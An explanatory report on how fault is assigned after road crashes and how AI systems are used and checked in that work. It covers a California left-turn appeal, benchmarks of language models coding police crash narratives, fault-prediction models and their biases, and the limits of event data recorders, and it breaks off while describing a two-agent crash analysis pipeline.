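# Human oversight of AI in road crash investigation and liability decisions

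## How a road crash becomes a finding of fault

Road crash investigation aims to establish how a collision happened and, usually, who was responsible. Police officers, insurance adjusters, courts and safety agencies each do some of this work, for different purposes and under different rules. AI systems now do some of it too. They read police reports, reconstruct vehicle movements, propose shares of fault from dashcam video and flag drivers for offences such as holding a phone at the wheel. In some crashes, an AI system was also driving. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people check these systems' output and remain accountable for the decisions that follow.

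A finding of fault is a decision by police, an insurer or a court that someone's conduct wrongly contributed to a crash. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation for the crash or to answer for it in criminal law. A finding of fault does not always create liability. For example, an insurer may find a driver at fault to price her next policy, but that finding does not require anyone to pay compensation.

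### A left turn in Beaumont

*Drury v. Ryan* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, arose from an ordinary crash. On a Friday afternoon in August 2018, Kathy Ryan was waiting in a left-turn pocket on Highland Springs Avenue in Beaumont, California, to cross three lanes of oncoming traffic into a grocery store car park. There was no signal or stop sign. Drivers in the two nearer lanes stopped and gestured her across, and she drove through all three lanes without stopping. In the third, Trisha Drury braked, veered right and hit the rear end of Ryan's car. Ryan felt a bump. Drury drove home, and says she developed severe pain and loss of mobility in her arm and neck over the following months.

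An officer at a crash scene first collects what will be gone by the next day: where the cars came to rest, tyre marks, debris and the names of witnesses. The California Highway Patrol's *Instructions for Completing the CHP 556, Narrative/Supplemental* (2021) sets the order of the write-up. In the fuller of two formats, the officer begins with the facts and keeps opinions out of them. The officer then records each person's own account, and may not simply note that a witness agreed with a driver. After these statements, the officer gives an opinion on how the crash unfolded, where the vehicles collided, what caused the crash and which party was most at fault, and must give the grounds for that opinion. In the manual's worked example, the officer concludes that a driver failed to yield when entering a highway. The grounds include a clear line of sight, 83 feet of tyre friction marks, and damage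 to the front of one car and the side of the other. The officer ends by recording any citation and any request for a prosecutor to review the case.

The officer also reduces the crash to codes on a form. Under the California Highway Patrol's *Instructions for Completing the CHP 555, Page 2, Traffic Crash Coding* (2021), the officer chooses one "primary crash factor", the driving action that in the officer's opinion best describes the main cause. This should be a Vehicle Code violation where possible, and the officer enters the number of the party most at fault beside it. The California Highway Patrol's *Collision Investigation Unit* page explains that both drivers can be at fault, in which case the officer may list the second driver's fault as an associated factor.

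These codes need careful handling because the same box records both cause and blame. If the driver most at fault was drunk, the primary factor must be drunk driving, even if that driver also ran a stop sign. This convention may be sensible for road safety statistics, but it explains less well why the two cars collided. A person or model that learns from these codes learns the convention along with the causes.

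Reconstruction means working out from physical and recorded evidence how the vehicles and people moved before and during a crash. It can draw on damage, marks, video and the event data recorder (EDR), a vehicle device that stores speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. Police in California rarely reconstruct ordinary crashes. The California Highway Patrol's *Responsibilities and Policies* (2024) reserves reconstruction for specialist teams. A crash with at most minor injuries normally gets a "routine" investigation, which the officer should submit for review within five business days.

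In Beaumont, an expert called by Ryan's own side put her speed on impact at about 20 miles per hour and Drury's at nine. Ryan had testified that she was going between five and seven, and in her earlier deposition had said between three and five.

### What happened, why, and who is to blame

The speeds establish part of what happened, but the search for why it happened has no natural stopping point. Ryan did not stop before the third lane. Drivers in the other two lanes had let her through, and their cars stood between her and the lane she still had to check, though she testified that she could see it clearly. The road layout left drivers to cross three lanes without a signal. The crash might not have happened if any one of these factors had been absent, and physics provides no way to rank them.

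To blame a driver is to say that their conduct fell short of a standard, which someone has to set. The general standard for California drivers is reasonable care. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), a model jury instruction, explains that this means keeping a lookout and controlling the vehicle's speed and movement. California's *Vehicle Code section 21801* sets a more specific duty for left turns, requiring the turning driver to yield to oncoming vehicles "close enough to constitute a hazard". The section doesn't fix a distance or speed for a hazard. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 704. Left Turns (Veh. Code, § 21801)* (2025), a hazard exists when a reasonably careful person would realise that there is a danger of collision. Even if a reconstruction gave every position and speed exactly, someone would still have to judge what a careful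 person would have realised.

The outcome of the Beaumont case depended on this step. At the 2022 trial, the judge instructed the jury on the left-turn statute and the reasonable-care standard but refused to add an instruction on negligence per se. The jury found that Ryan had not been negligent. Under negligence per se, the law presumes that a driver was negligent if she broke a safety statute and so injured someone the legislature wanted to protect, in a way it wanted to prevent. The driver can rebut the presumption by showing that she did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

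In March 2025 the California Court of Appeal reversed. The judges wrote that the jurors knew the words of the statute but "not what they should do with it". They reasoned that Ryan's car could not have reached 20 miles per hour if she had stopped to check the third lane, so she had neither stopped nor checked, and was therefore in breach. Under a 1962 precedent, *In re Kirk*, a driver waved through by someone in one lane must still yield to hazards in the next.

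Ryan's side made a plausible argument that the left-turn duty already includes reasonableness, so the instructions the jury heard covered the point. They relied on an earlier appeal about a motorist who clipped a cyclist's pedal while leaving a car park, in which the court had held that a jury that found reasonable care would also have found no violation. The California Court of Appeal distinguished that case because the motorist had stopped and was inching forward to see past a wall and a hedge. The distinction seems fair. The evidence stayed the same between the verdict and the reversal, and only the view of what the jury needed to know about the law changed. The judges ordered a new trial, so more than six years after the crash, no one had been found at fault.

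### From breach to payment

To win compensation, an injured person must prove duty, breach, causation and damages, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*. Drury drove home after the bump, and even if she proved a breach, she would still have to show that the bump caused the trouble in her arm and neck. Her own driving could also be questioned. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2003), even a driver with the right of way must use reasonable care to avoid a crash. A jury can therefore find both drivers negligent and apply comparative fault, which divides blame in percentages and reduces each party's compensation accordingly.

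Insurers settle many claims without a jury. American Family Insurance, a US insurer, says its adjusters weigh photographs and other physical evidence, driver and witness accounts, and the police report. An adjuster's discretion depends on the jurisdiction, and the outcome of the Beaumont crash differs under three sets of rules.

Ontario's *Fault Determination Rules* (1990) leave the least room for judgment. A driver who turns left into the path of an oncoming car is 100 per cent at fault, and the insurer must disregard weather, visibility and the point of contact on the car. The rule is worded for adjacent lanes, but if it also applies to a car three lanes over, Ryan is entirely at fault.

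Under the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *211 CMR 74.00* (2017), insurers presume that a driver who turns left across another's path is more than 50 per cent at fault, unless the evidence shows otherwise. They presume the same of a driver who runs into the rear section of another vehicle, as Drury did. On a plain reading, both presumptions apply to this crash, but two drivers cannot each be more than 50 per cent at fault, so the adjuster still has to weigh the evidence.

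In California an insurer may treat a driver as "principally at-fault" only if her conduct was at least 51 per cent of the legal cause. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Determination of "Principally at-Fault" Accidents*, the insurer starts by presuming that a driver who was hit from behind was not principally at fault, provided she has no traffic conviction from the crash. Ryan would start with that presumption in her favour. The determination governs her driving record and good-driver discount but does not decide what she owes Drury.

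### Four decision-makers and what they do with doubt

| Who decides | Purpose | Standard | If the evidence does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Record the crash, support prevention, propose charges | The officer's reasoned opinion; for charges, adequate evidence on each element of the offence | The officer marks the cause "unknown" |
| Insurer | Settle claims, price policies | Varies by jurisdiction, from fixed rules to a 51 per cent share of the cause | Some Ontario rules split fault 50/50; otherwise ordinary law applies |
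| Court | Award compensation or convict | Civil: more likely true than not. Criminal: beyond a reasonable doubt | The side with the burden of proof loses |
| Safety investigator | Prevent a repetition | No party carries a burden of proof | No party wins or loses |

The civil standard of proof and the Californian insurer's 51 per cent look similar but measure different things. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove* (2025), a party must persuade the jury that a fact is more likely to be true than not true, which is a degree of belief. The insurer's figure is a share of responsibility for the crash, and an adjuster might be nearly certain that a driver's share is 30 per cent. A percentage from an AI system could be either, so anyone acting on it needs to know which it is.

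The last column matters just as much for AI. An Ontario insurer assigns each driver 50 per cent of the fault when nobody can establish which of two cars entered an unsigned intersection first. A California officer facing conflicting statements and no physical evidence can leave the cause undetermined. A model needs a similar option, called abstention, so that it can answer that the evidence does not settle the question instead of always naming a culprit.

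California's *Vehicle Code section 20013* bars crash reports from evidence in any civil or criminal trial arising from the crash. Insurance adjusters still read them, so a police officer's opinion of who was most at fault can influence a settlement without being tested in court.

Safety investigators work separately from the process of finding fault. In the United States, the best known are at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The Code of Federal Regulations' *49 CFR 831.4* (2017) describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties" that do not determine rights, liabilities or blame. The Board would be unlikely to investigate a minor collision outside a grocery store. If it did, its investigators could examine the unsignalled turn across three lanes, which a negligence trial between two drivers would probably not cover.

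### Where AI enters

AI can be used in this process to interpret evidence. A language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and write, can extract the type of crash or its contributing factors from an officer's narrative. A vision-language model can also process images or video. Other systems estimate speeds and movements from recorded data. These tasks nominally concern facts and causes, but a cause that a model extracts from a police report may actually be the officer's opinion about who was to blame.

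Other systems propose fault directly, by naming the party most responsible or suggesting each party's percentage of fault. To do this they need a legal standard, which developers may state explicitly or the models may learn from past decisions. AI enforcement cameras flag suspected offences even when there has been no crash. For example, a system may flag a driver who seems to be holding a phone, and a penalty may follow.

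AI may also be the driver under investigation, and here the question to ask is who had to watch the road. With driver assistance, a system steers or brakes while a human remains the driver and must supervise. An automated driving system does all the driving under set conditions without continuous human supervision. The engineering body SAE International divides the range into six levels, which the California Highway Patrol use on their crash form:

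- At Level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency interventions.
- Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise are the manual's examples of Level 2.
- At Level 3 an automated system drives within its set conditions, and the human may look away but must take over on request.
- At Level 4 the system needs no human to respond within those conditions, and at Level 5 there are no such limits.

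Officers use separate boxes to record which automation features the car had and which were engaged at the time of the crash. They need both because a human drives a Level 2 car without automation when those features are switched off.

Liability tends to fall on whoever is driving or supervising the vehicle. When no human is doing either, it may shift towards manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators under product liability, the law on defective goods, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm considers liability unclear at Level 3, where the system drives but can ask a human to take over, because the system may ask too late or the human may fail to respond. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue notices of noncompliance to the companies behind automated vehicles that break traffic law. The standard of care is less settled, as scholars have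 debated a "reasonable computer driver" test equivalent to the one for human drivers, but legislatures have not adopted it.

### Forms of human review

Human review means that a person with the power to change an AI output examines it before or after it takes effect. Long before AI, people in crash investigation had to check other people's work in similar ways.

One form of oversight is sign-off before a decision. The California Highway Patrol reviews crash reports before releasing them, and an area commander or a designee must approve every report on a fatal crash. If an investigator used techniques beyond the reviewer's training, the report goes to someone with at least as much training as the investigator. Sign-off is slow because it covers every case, and a tired reviewer can approve reports without checking them properly.

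Review on request begins with a complaint. A California insurer that finds its customer principally at fault must give the reasons in writing, and the customer then has 30 days to ask for reconsideration. Under the California Code of Regulations, a different employee or agent must make the new decision and explain it. This kind of review costs less because most people never ask for it, but that also leaves mistakes uncorrected when people don't understand the notice or don't think a challenge is worth the effort.

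In after-the-fact sampling, reviewers check a portion of decisions that have already taken effect. A good sample can show how often a system errs and whether it errs more against some drivers than others, but the review doesn't correct errors in cases outside the sample.

All these forms are open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Highway Patrol's rule about equal training is a sensible safeguard when one officer checks another's reconstruction, but it is less clear what equal training would mean for an officer or adjuster who checks a model.

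## Language models reading police crash reports in Arkansas

State agencies build their crash statistics from the codes that officers enter for fields such as collision type, lighting and road surface, because computers can count them. Officers' narratives often contain details that have no code, but until recently a person had to read each narrative to extract these details.

*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) tested how closely language models could reproduce the official codes from police narratives alone. The researchers started with 5,587 narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas between 2015 and 2025, and 5,889 coded records. The two files shared no crash numbers, so the researchers matched narratives to records by date, road name and time of day, allowing a five-minute difference. This produced 4,194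 usable crashes. The narratives averaged only 35 words.

The study used six models: GPT-5.5 (High) and GPT-5.5 Instant from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. All three companies have since released newer versions. Each model coded six attributes of every crash: its manner (head-on, angle, single-vehicle and so on), whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, the type of intersection, whether it happened in a work zone, the road surface and the light. The models were instructed to rely on what the narrative stated or strongly supported, and to abstain by returning the code 999 if they could not determine an attribute.

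### How the models scored

Agreement, the share of answers that match the official code, can mislead when most crashes have the same code for an attribute. About 98% of these crashes happened outside work zones, so a program that always answers "no work zone" matches the official record about 98% of the time without using the reports.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far a system improved on chance:

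κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each code appears in the system's answers and in the official record. For the program that always answers "no work zone", observed and chance agreement are both 98%, so its kappa is 0, while a perfect match would score 1.

Coverage is the share of answers in which a system gave a specific code instead of abstaining (999). The last column of the table below shows agreement for those answers only.

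| System | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Coverage | Agreement on committed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest code | 0.765 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.765 |
| Keyword rules | 0.571 | 0.264 | 0.672 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 (High) | 0.385 | 0.275 | 0.432 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.378 | 0.266 | 0.428 | 0.879 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.328 | 0.881 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.280 | 0.237 | 0.294 | 0.945 |
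| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.280 | 0.228 | 0.296 | 0.939 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.227 | 0.098 | 0.251 | 0.898 |

The keyword rules are a short program that searches for particular words. If "sideswipe" appears, it codes a sideswipe, and if nothing about construction appears, it records no work zone. Bharati and colleagues call these rules deliberately crude. The rules still scored higher than every model on agreement and about the same as the best two on kappa. On these figures alone, an agency would have little reason to pay for a language model.

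### What an abstention means

The agreement column understates how well the models read the reports. An abstention (999) counts as a disagreement whenever the official record contains a specific code, as it does for all but 50 of the 25,164 values. GPT-5.5 (High) abstained on about 14,300 values. It gave a code for the other 10,900 or so, and about 1,200 of those codes conflicted with the official record. Abstentions therefore made up more than nine-tenths of its disagreements.

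The abstentions fell very unevenly across the six attributes:

| Attribute | Agreement, lowest to highest model | Share of crashes with the commonest official code | Crashes on which all six models abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist involvement | 0.582–0.975 | 87.1% | 0% |
| Crash manner | 0.534–0.788 | 54.5% | 1.2% |
| Intersection type | 0.005–0.443 | 80.2% | 41.3% |
| Work zone | 0.002–0.092 | 97.9% | 81.9% |
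| Road surface | 0.008–0.014 | 83.9% | 95.5% |
| Light | 0.005–0.006 | 55.3% | 99.5% |

Suppose an officer writes that a car left the road on a curve and hit a tree. A reader learns the manner of the crash and that no pedestrian was involved, but cannot tell whether it was dark or the road was wet. The official coders worked from the full crash report, where the officer had recorded both. A model given only that sentence would be correct to abstain on light and road surface, but the scoring would count each abstention as an error.

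Work zones are slightly different. If a narrative doesn't mention roadworks, there probably weren't any, and the keyword rules assume this. The models mostly returned 999. Instructing them to answer "no" when roadworks weren't mentioned would probably have raised their agreement on this attribute from below 0.1 to about 0.98, without improving their reading of the narratives.

This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because nobody checked what each narrative contained. The 50 values that the official coders marked "unknown" help only a little. All six models returned 999 for every crash with unknown light, but they did the same for nearly every other crash. On intersection type, GPT-5.5 (High) abstained on 9 of the 19 unknowns and answered the other 10. It may have found information in those narratives that the coders missed, or it may have guessed.

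When the models committed to an answer, it matched the official code 88 to 95% of the time, but each model chose which questions to answer. Claude Fable 5 had the highest match rate but answered only 29% of the questions. The mistakes could also affect who is found at fault. GPT-5.5 (High) coded 119 angle crashes as head-on, 18% of all angle crashes, and coded 62 head-on crashes as angle. A head-on crash suggests that someone crossed the centre line, while an angle crash suggests that someone failed to give way.

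The study has other limitations. Bharati and colleagues ran each model once, with one set of instructions, through ordinary consumer websites. They uploaded a year of narratives at a time, around 500 on average, and a model might do better with one narrative per conversation. A quarter of the narratives had no match among the coded records, and nobody independently verified the matches. However, the results barely changed when the team kept only pairs with identical times.

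The official codes are the larger problem because no one had checked them against other evidence. The same officer may have written the narrative and filled in the codes, so a mistake could appear in both. The study also did not test human readers on the same 35 words, so it does not show how well a person would have done.

### Human readers in Texas

In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), three people with graduate training in transport safety did the same task as the models. They read 400 Texas narratives and answered questions such as whether the officer mentioned alcohol, fatigue or a phone. They had to label what the officer wrote, not what probably happened. This largely avoids the problem that arose in Arkansas with narratives that don't mention a factor, because a reader can answer "did the officer mention drugs?" even when the narrative is about something else.

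Three models answered the same questions under the same written criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol were newer versions of models in the Arkansas test. The third, TypeSafe's Jev, is much cheaper and returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's flags that were right) with recall (the share of true cases it flagged). Fable 5.1 scored 0.967, Jev 0.908 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.885. GPT-5.6 Sol's flags were rarely wrong, but it missed nearly a fifth of the true cases.

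These scores are good, but Rafe and Das left out 49 judgements on which the human readers disagreed or were unsure. If all 49 counted as errors, Jev's score would fall to 0.875.

They then compared Jev's answers with the official Texas codes and found much lower agreement. On drug involvement, the model's kappa was 0.96 against the human readers and 0.48 against the codes. It scored lower against the codes on all nine factors that had a code, with a median gap of 0.26. The main reason is that officers often mention a factor in the narrative but leave the matching box empty, so a correct reading counts as a false alarm. The Arkansas figures may understate the models' performance for the same reason, although the attributes there were different and nobody has measured the effect.

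The human readers checked 102 cases in which Jev had flagged a factor that the codes lacked, and they confirmed 59%. The rate was 77% for factors that Jev identified well and 24% for those it identified poorly, such as wrong-way driving. An agency that overwrote its codes with Jev's answers would therefore correct some errors but introduce others.

Rafe and Das also calculated what share of flagged reports a person would have to read for 90% of the accepted flags to be correct. The share was zero for six of the 16 factors and 72% for wrong-way driving. This measure is useful for planning a reviewer's time, but it covers only the reports that the model flagged. Vehicle defects needed essentially no review by this measure, yet Jev missed nearly half of the narratives in which an officer mentioned one. Reviewers who read only the flagged reports will not find a burst tyre or failed brake that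 the model missed, even though such a defect could clear the driver in a liability dispute.

An agency would have to test each model's stated probabilities before using them to decide which reports a person reads. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate of the three models, but its probabilities were too high overall. GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities closely matched the human labels, even though it missed more cases.

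### What the officer never saw

The Texas comparison shows how well a model reads what the officer wrote, but it can't show whether the officer knew what had happened. Phone use is a good test of the officer's knowledge because it leaves so little evidence at the roadside. Official figures on distracted driving depend heavily on what officers find out. *Distracted driving*, a page from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, uses police-reported data to put deaths in crashes involving distraction at 3,208 in 2024.

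The institute's study *Undercounting of cellphone use in police crash reports* (Cox, Teoh and MacInnis, 2026) linked nearly 17,000 police-reported crashes in four states to records from safe-driving apps, which drivers install voluntarily, often for an insurance discount. The apps log calls, handling of the phone and whether the screen is unlocked. They recorded phone use in the 30 seconds before the crash in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, while officers noted it in less than 1%. The institute concludes that police reports may undercount phone use by a factor of at least seven.

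A much-quoted figure of 96% comes from Leadfoot (2026), in *Study*, on the car news site FuelArc. Leadfoot recalculated the gap between phone data and police reports from the table in IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), leaving out passive use, such as a navigation screen that nobody touched, and adding up the calls and physical handling. This gave 751 cases in the 30 seconds before impact, against 28 in the police reports, a gap of about 96%. For the ten seconds before impact, the phone data contain 379 cases and the gap is 93%.

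The arithmetic is right, but it compares two totals. The police and phone data showed the same activity in only three crashes, according to IIHS, so the comparison doesn't mean that officers caught 28 of the 751 cases. Some of the gap also has innocent explanations. The institute didn't know who was at fault or whether the phone had anything to do with the crash, and an officer who left out a call that ended 25 seconds before the crash may have thought it irrelevant. The researchers paired crashes within 15 minutes and one mile of each other, so a few pairs could be wrong. None of this seems likely to account for a sevenfold difference.

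Reading the narratives more closely recovers some of the phone use that the codes miss. Rafe and Das estimate that the Texas codes attribute 732 injury and fatal crashes a year to phone use, and that the narratives add another 1,334. Human readers confirmed 90% of the extra phone flags they checked. But overall, phone use turned up in fewer than 1% of Texas narratives. This can be compared only roughly with the 7 or 8% figure, which comes from app users in four states rather than all Texas drivers. The gap still suggests that most phone use is never written into the narratives, so no reader could find it there.

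### Learning whom the officer blamed

Crash manner and phone use are questions of fact, but Michigan officers also record a "hazardous action" for each driver, such as failing to yield, or "none". The Toyota-sponsored study *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this code as the officer's opinion of primary fault and treats it as a stand-in for liability.

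Researchers further trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on reports of two-vehicle crashes from 2019 to 2023. The model sorted each crash into one of seven groups: five kinds of hazardous action, no hazardous action, and hazardous actions by both drivers. On 87,347 crashes held back for testing, it chose the same group as the police officers 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the best of four conventional machine-learning models.

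Chen and colleagues assembled the model's input from database fields, including the type of crash, the road, the weather and the drivers' ages. Despite the paper's title, the input did not include officers' prose. If the input includes a rear-end collision, "unable to stop in time" is a fairly safe prediction. The model performed best on such cases, with an F1 score of 0.91 for speeding and stopping violations.

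The model did very badly on the cases people are most likely to dispute. It identified about 2% of the 1,540 test crashes in which officers had blamed both drivers, almost none of the 2,515 cases of careless or reckless driving, and only 14% of the 2,120 in which neither driver had done anything hazardous. These groups are small, so they hardly affect the overall accuracy. But an insurer applying comparative fault needs to know when both drivers contributed, and this model would almost always pick a single violation instead.

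The model also had no way to abstain. Before training, Chen and colleagues removed records whose hazardous action was "other" or "unknown", a common way to clean data. A model trained on the remaining records learns to assign a specific hazardous action to every crash.

Another of their experiments is more worrying than they suggest. They replaced all the drivers in the test crashes with 16- and 17-year-olds and left everything else unchanged. The median predicted probability of a speeding or stopping violation rose by 16%, and the median predicted probability of no hazardous action fell by 14%. Chen and colleagues note that this fits what is known about teenage drivers. The result may be useful for planning a road safety campaign, but it would be unfair as a finding about one driver, because her age is not evidence of how fast she was going.

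### When the manufacturer writes the report

Rwejuna, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *CrashML Analyzer*, report higher accuracy on 563 California reports of crashes involving automated vehicles from 2019 to 2024. The automated vehicle was not at fault in 69.4% of cases and fully at fault in 22.6%. Three conventional machine-learning models, using features from the forms and the written descriptions, reproduced the reported fault with 96% accuracy on average, compared with about 69% for a program that always cleared the automated vehicle. Rwejuna and colleagues propose the tool as an early indicator of fault that could replace "tedious manual review".

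It matters that the manufacturers, not the police, wrote these reports. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required the manufacturer testing the vehicle to report a collision to the state within ten days. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer filled in the form and certified it under penalty of perjury. The company therefore had an interest in how the report described the crash.

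Alam and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to extract information from 970 of these reports, dated between 2014 and 2026. In the extracted data, the other road user was to blame in 83% of cases and the automated vehicle in 14%. This may be largely true, since in more than a quarter of the crashes someone had driven into the back of a stopped automated vehicle, and drivers who do that are often at fault.

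The reports often lack the details needed to check the reported blame. The extraction found no speed for the automated vehicle in 76% of them, no lane position in 76%, and no speed for the other vehicle in 88%. A company that tests automated vehicles presumably has good records of its own car's speed, so at least that gap comes from what the form asked for or what the company chose to include. The threat of perjury discourages false statements much more than omissions. Alam and colleagues warn against treating the reported blame as the truth about who caused a crash, and that seems right.

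The 96% therefore measures how well a program predicts the fault attached to accounts that one party wrote. If those accounts are biased towards the company, an accurate model's predictions will be too, and a more accurate model will reproduce the bias more closely. An insurer that used the tool instead of manual review would settle claims largely on the manufacturer's version of events, and the other driver might never find out.

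California's reporting rules changed on 28 April 2026. Under *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, manufacturers must now follow the federal reporting scheme, with a five-day report, updates and monthly reports on a new template. They still write the reports themselves. A model trained on the old forms would need testing on the new ones, preferably against evidence from sources other than the manufacturer.

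### Which reports need a person

Language models are well suited to finding details that officers have recorded in more crash narratives than any staff could read. Good uses include identifying crashes that involved pedestrians, fatigue, animals in the road or loss of grip on wet roads, provided the agency has tested its chosen model against human readers on each question. A wrong answer does limited harm in a statewide count, and the agency can measure how often errors occur by checking a sample.

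Models can also help people decide which official records to check. In Arkansas, all six models agreed with each other on the crash manner but contradicted the official code in 1.7% of crashes, or about 70 cases over eleven years. One person could review those in a few days. The code will be wrong in some of these cases but not all, so the reviewer would need to check each one against the original report.

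A person needs to assess fault from the start, as well as any question the narrative does not answer. This is particularly important for fault where both drivers may have contributed to the crash or where the writer of the report had a stake in the outcome. The reviewer needs the photographs, witness statements, phone records and any data from the cars' event data recorders, which AI can also help to interpret. The reviewer also needs to know who or what wrote the narrative, since some police departments now use AI to draft their reports. A reviewer who sees only the same 35 words as the model can check whether it read them correctly, but cannot tell what the officer left out.

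## Reconstructing the seconds before rear-end collisions

A car's event data recorder (EDR) can show how fast the car was going and whether the driver braked, details that an officer's narrative can leave unclear. In a rear-end collision, the damage usually shows which car hit which, so a dispute is more likely to be about what both drivers did in the preceding seconds. Investigators have long estimated speeds from marks on the road. Language models can now help with the recorder data. One system matched or beat human analysts at choosing the right record, but the test was narrower than the system's perfect score suggests.

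### What an event data recorder stores

An EDR continuously overwrites a short buffer of data from the car's systems. The device copies the buffer to permanent memory if a crash reaches a trigger threshold or fires an airbag, so a gentle bump may leave no record.

US rules don't require carmakers to fit an event data recorder (EDR), but they standardise the data from any EDR that is fitted. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates in *Event Data Recorders* (2024) that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a compliant device. It must store the car's speed, the position of the accelerator or throttle, and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the five seconds before the trigger. It also stores the driver's seat belt status, the airbag timing and the change in speed during the impact. Steering and anti-lock braking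 data are optional.

The EDR takes two readings a second. At 60 km/h a car travels more than eight metres between readings, and a driver can press and release the brake without the EDR registering it. A reading of "brake on" doesn't show how hard the driver pressed, and a foot resting on the pedal can produce the same reading. The time of each reading is also uncertain, since one labelled one second before the trigger may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the trigger and the trigger itself.

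A five-second recording is often too short. A study for the regulator by Virginia Tech researchers found that drivers' actions before rear-end crashes lasted a median of 4.5 seconds, but that a recording would have to last 12.3 seconds to cover 90% of cases. It also found that the five-second window missed the start of steering in 80% of rear-end crashes. The steering figure is less reliable because few of the older cars in the sample recorded steering and, according to SAE International, some registered only movements of more than 16 degrees. General Motors argued that eight seconds was enough. The regulator chose 20 seconds at ten readings a second, mainly because drivers take so long to approach and cross intersections.

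NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule in force since 17 June 2026, postponed the original September 2027 deadline for carmakers to adopt the longer recording. The requirement now applies to 25% of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles built from 1 September 2028, and the share rises by 25 percentage points a year to reach 100% from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033. Older cars will stay on the road long after that, so investigators will work with five-second records for many years.

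Longer records still won't show what the driver saw, because the federal definition of EDR data, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, excludes audio and video. They can't show whether the driver was looking at the road, whether the car in front had working brake lights or whether low sun hid them. The rule also doesn't require an EDR to record whether a human or an automated system was driving. In the 2026 rulemaking, an engineers' group asked for a standard for recording this, but NHTSA declined because the request was outside the proposal's scope.

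### Wheel speed and road speed

An event data recorder (EDR) normally gets a car's speed from sensors on the wheels or the transmission. *A Compendium of Passenger Vehicle Event Data Recorder Literature* (Bortles, Biever et al., 2016) compares EDR values with measurements from independent instruments across 27 published papers. In steady driving, the recorded speeds were close to the true ones but tended to be slightly low. Under hard braking, the wheels turn more slowly than the car is moving, so the EDR understates the speed by more. In one test, the EDR reading was 12 mph below the true speed of 35 mph.

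The error favours the driver who braked hard, at least on the question of speeding. An investigator can reduce it by using readings from before the braking began, if the five seconds of data go back that far. A language model that copies the last speed before impact into a report would need to account for this error, and so would the person checking the report.

### Speed from skid marks

When there is no usable record, an investigator may calculate speed from the length of the skid marks. A sliding car loses its energy of motion to friction with the road. If a car of mass m slides a distance d to a stop, then

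½mv² = μmgd

where v is the speed at the start of the slide, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. The mass cancels out, leaving

v = √(2μgd)

Suppose the marks are 20 metres long and the speed limit is 60 km/h.

| Friction (μ) | Speed at start of slide | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 55 km/h | Under |
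| 0.7 | 60 km/h (59.7 before rounding) | Just under |
| 0.8 | 64 km/h | Over |

The driver was speeding if μ was above about 0.71 and within the limit if it was below. Two experts can therefore agree on the length of the marks, do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether the driver broke the law. An expert can narrow the range of possible values for μ by skidding a test car on the same stretch of road, but the surface may have been wetter or colder on the day of the crash, and the test car may have different tyres.

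The formula also assumes that the car slid to a stop, but in a rear-end collision the striking car is usually still moving when it hits. If its speed at impact was u, the formula becomes v = √(u² + 2μgd). With an impact speed of 30 km/h, the same 20 metres give 63 km/h for a μ of 0.6 and 67 km/h for 0.7, so the driver is now over the limit on either assumption. The investigator still needs to find the impact speed, and the EDR, an obvious source, is likely to give readings that are too low at this point.

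### Two language models and a crash file

In *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) from the University of Michigan and Toyota used language models for a different part of crash investigation. They studied 277 crashes in which a car hit the back of one that was slowing down. The cases came from a federal database, the Crash Investigation Sampling System, whose investigators visit crash scenes, draw diagrams and collect EDR data.

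A conventional program first turns each database entry into text. It writes one document describing the vehicles, road and sequence of impacts, and another setting out the EDR readings. It leaves the scene diagram as an image. Two "agents", which here means language models with separate instructions, then work in sequence:

1. The first agent, Claude 3.7, reads the scene description and the diagram and writes an account of the crash. If they conflict, it must give priority to the text. Xu and colleagues chose this model because the others they tried tended to read the logos and labels on the diagrams instead of working out where the cars were.
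2. The second agent reads that account with the EDR document. It names the striking and struck vehicles in the first collision, picks the EDR record that best matches that collision for each car, and explains its choices. The team tested DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in this role.

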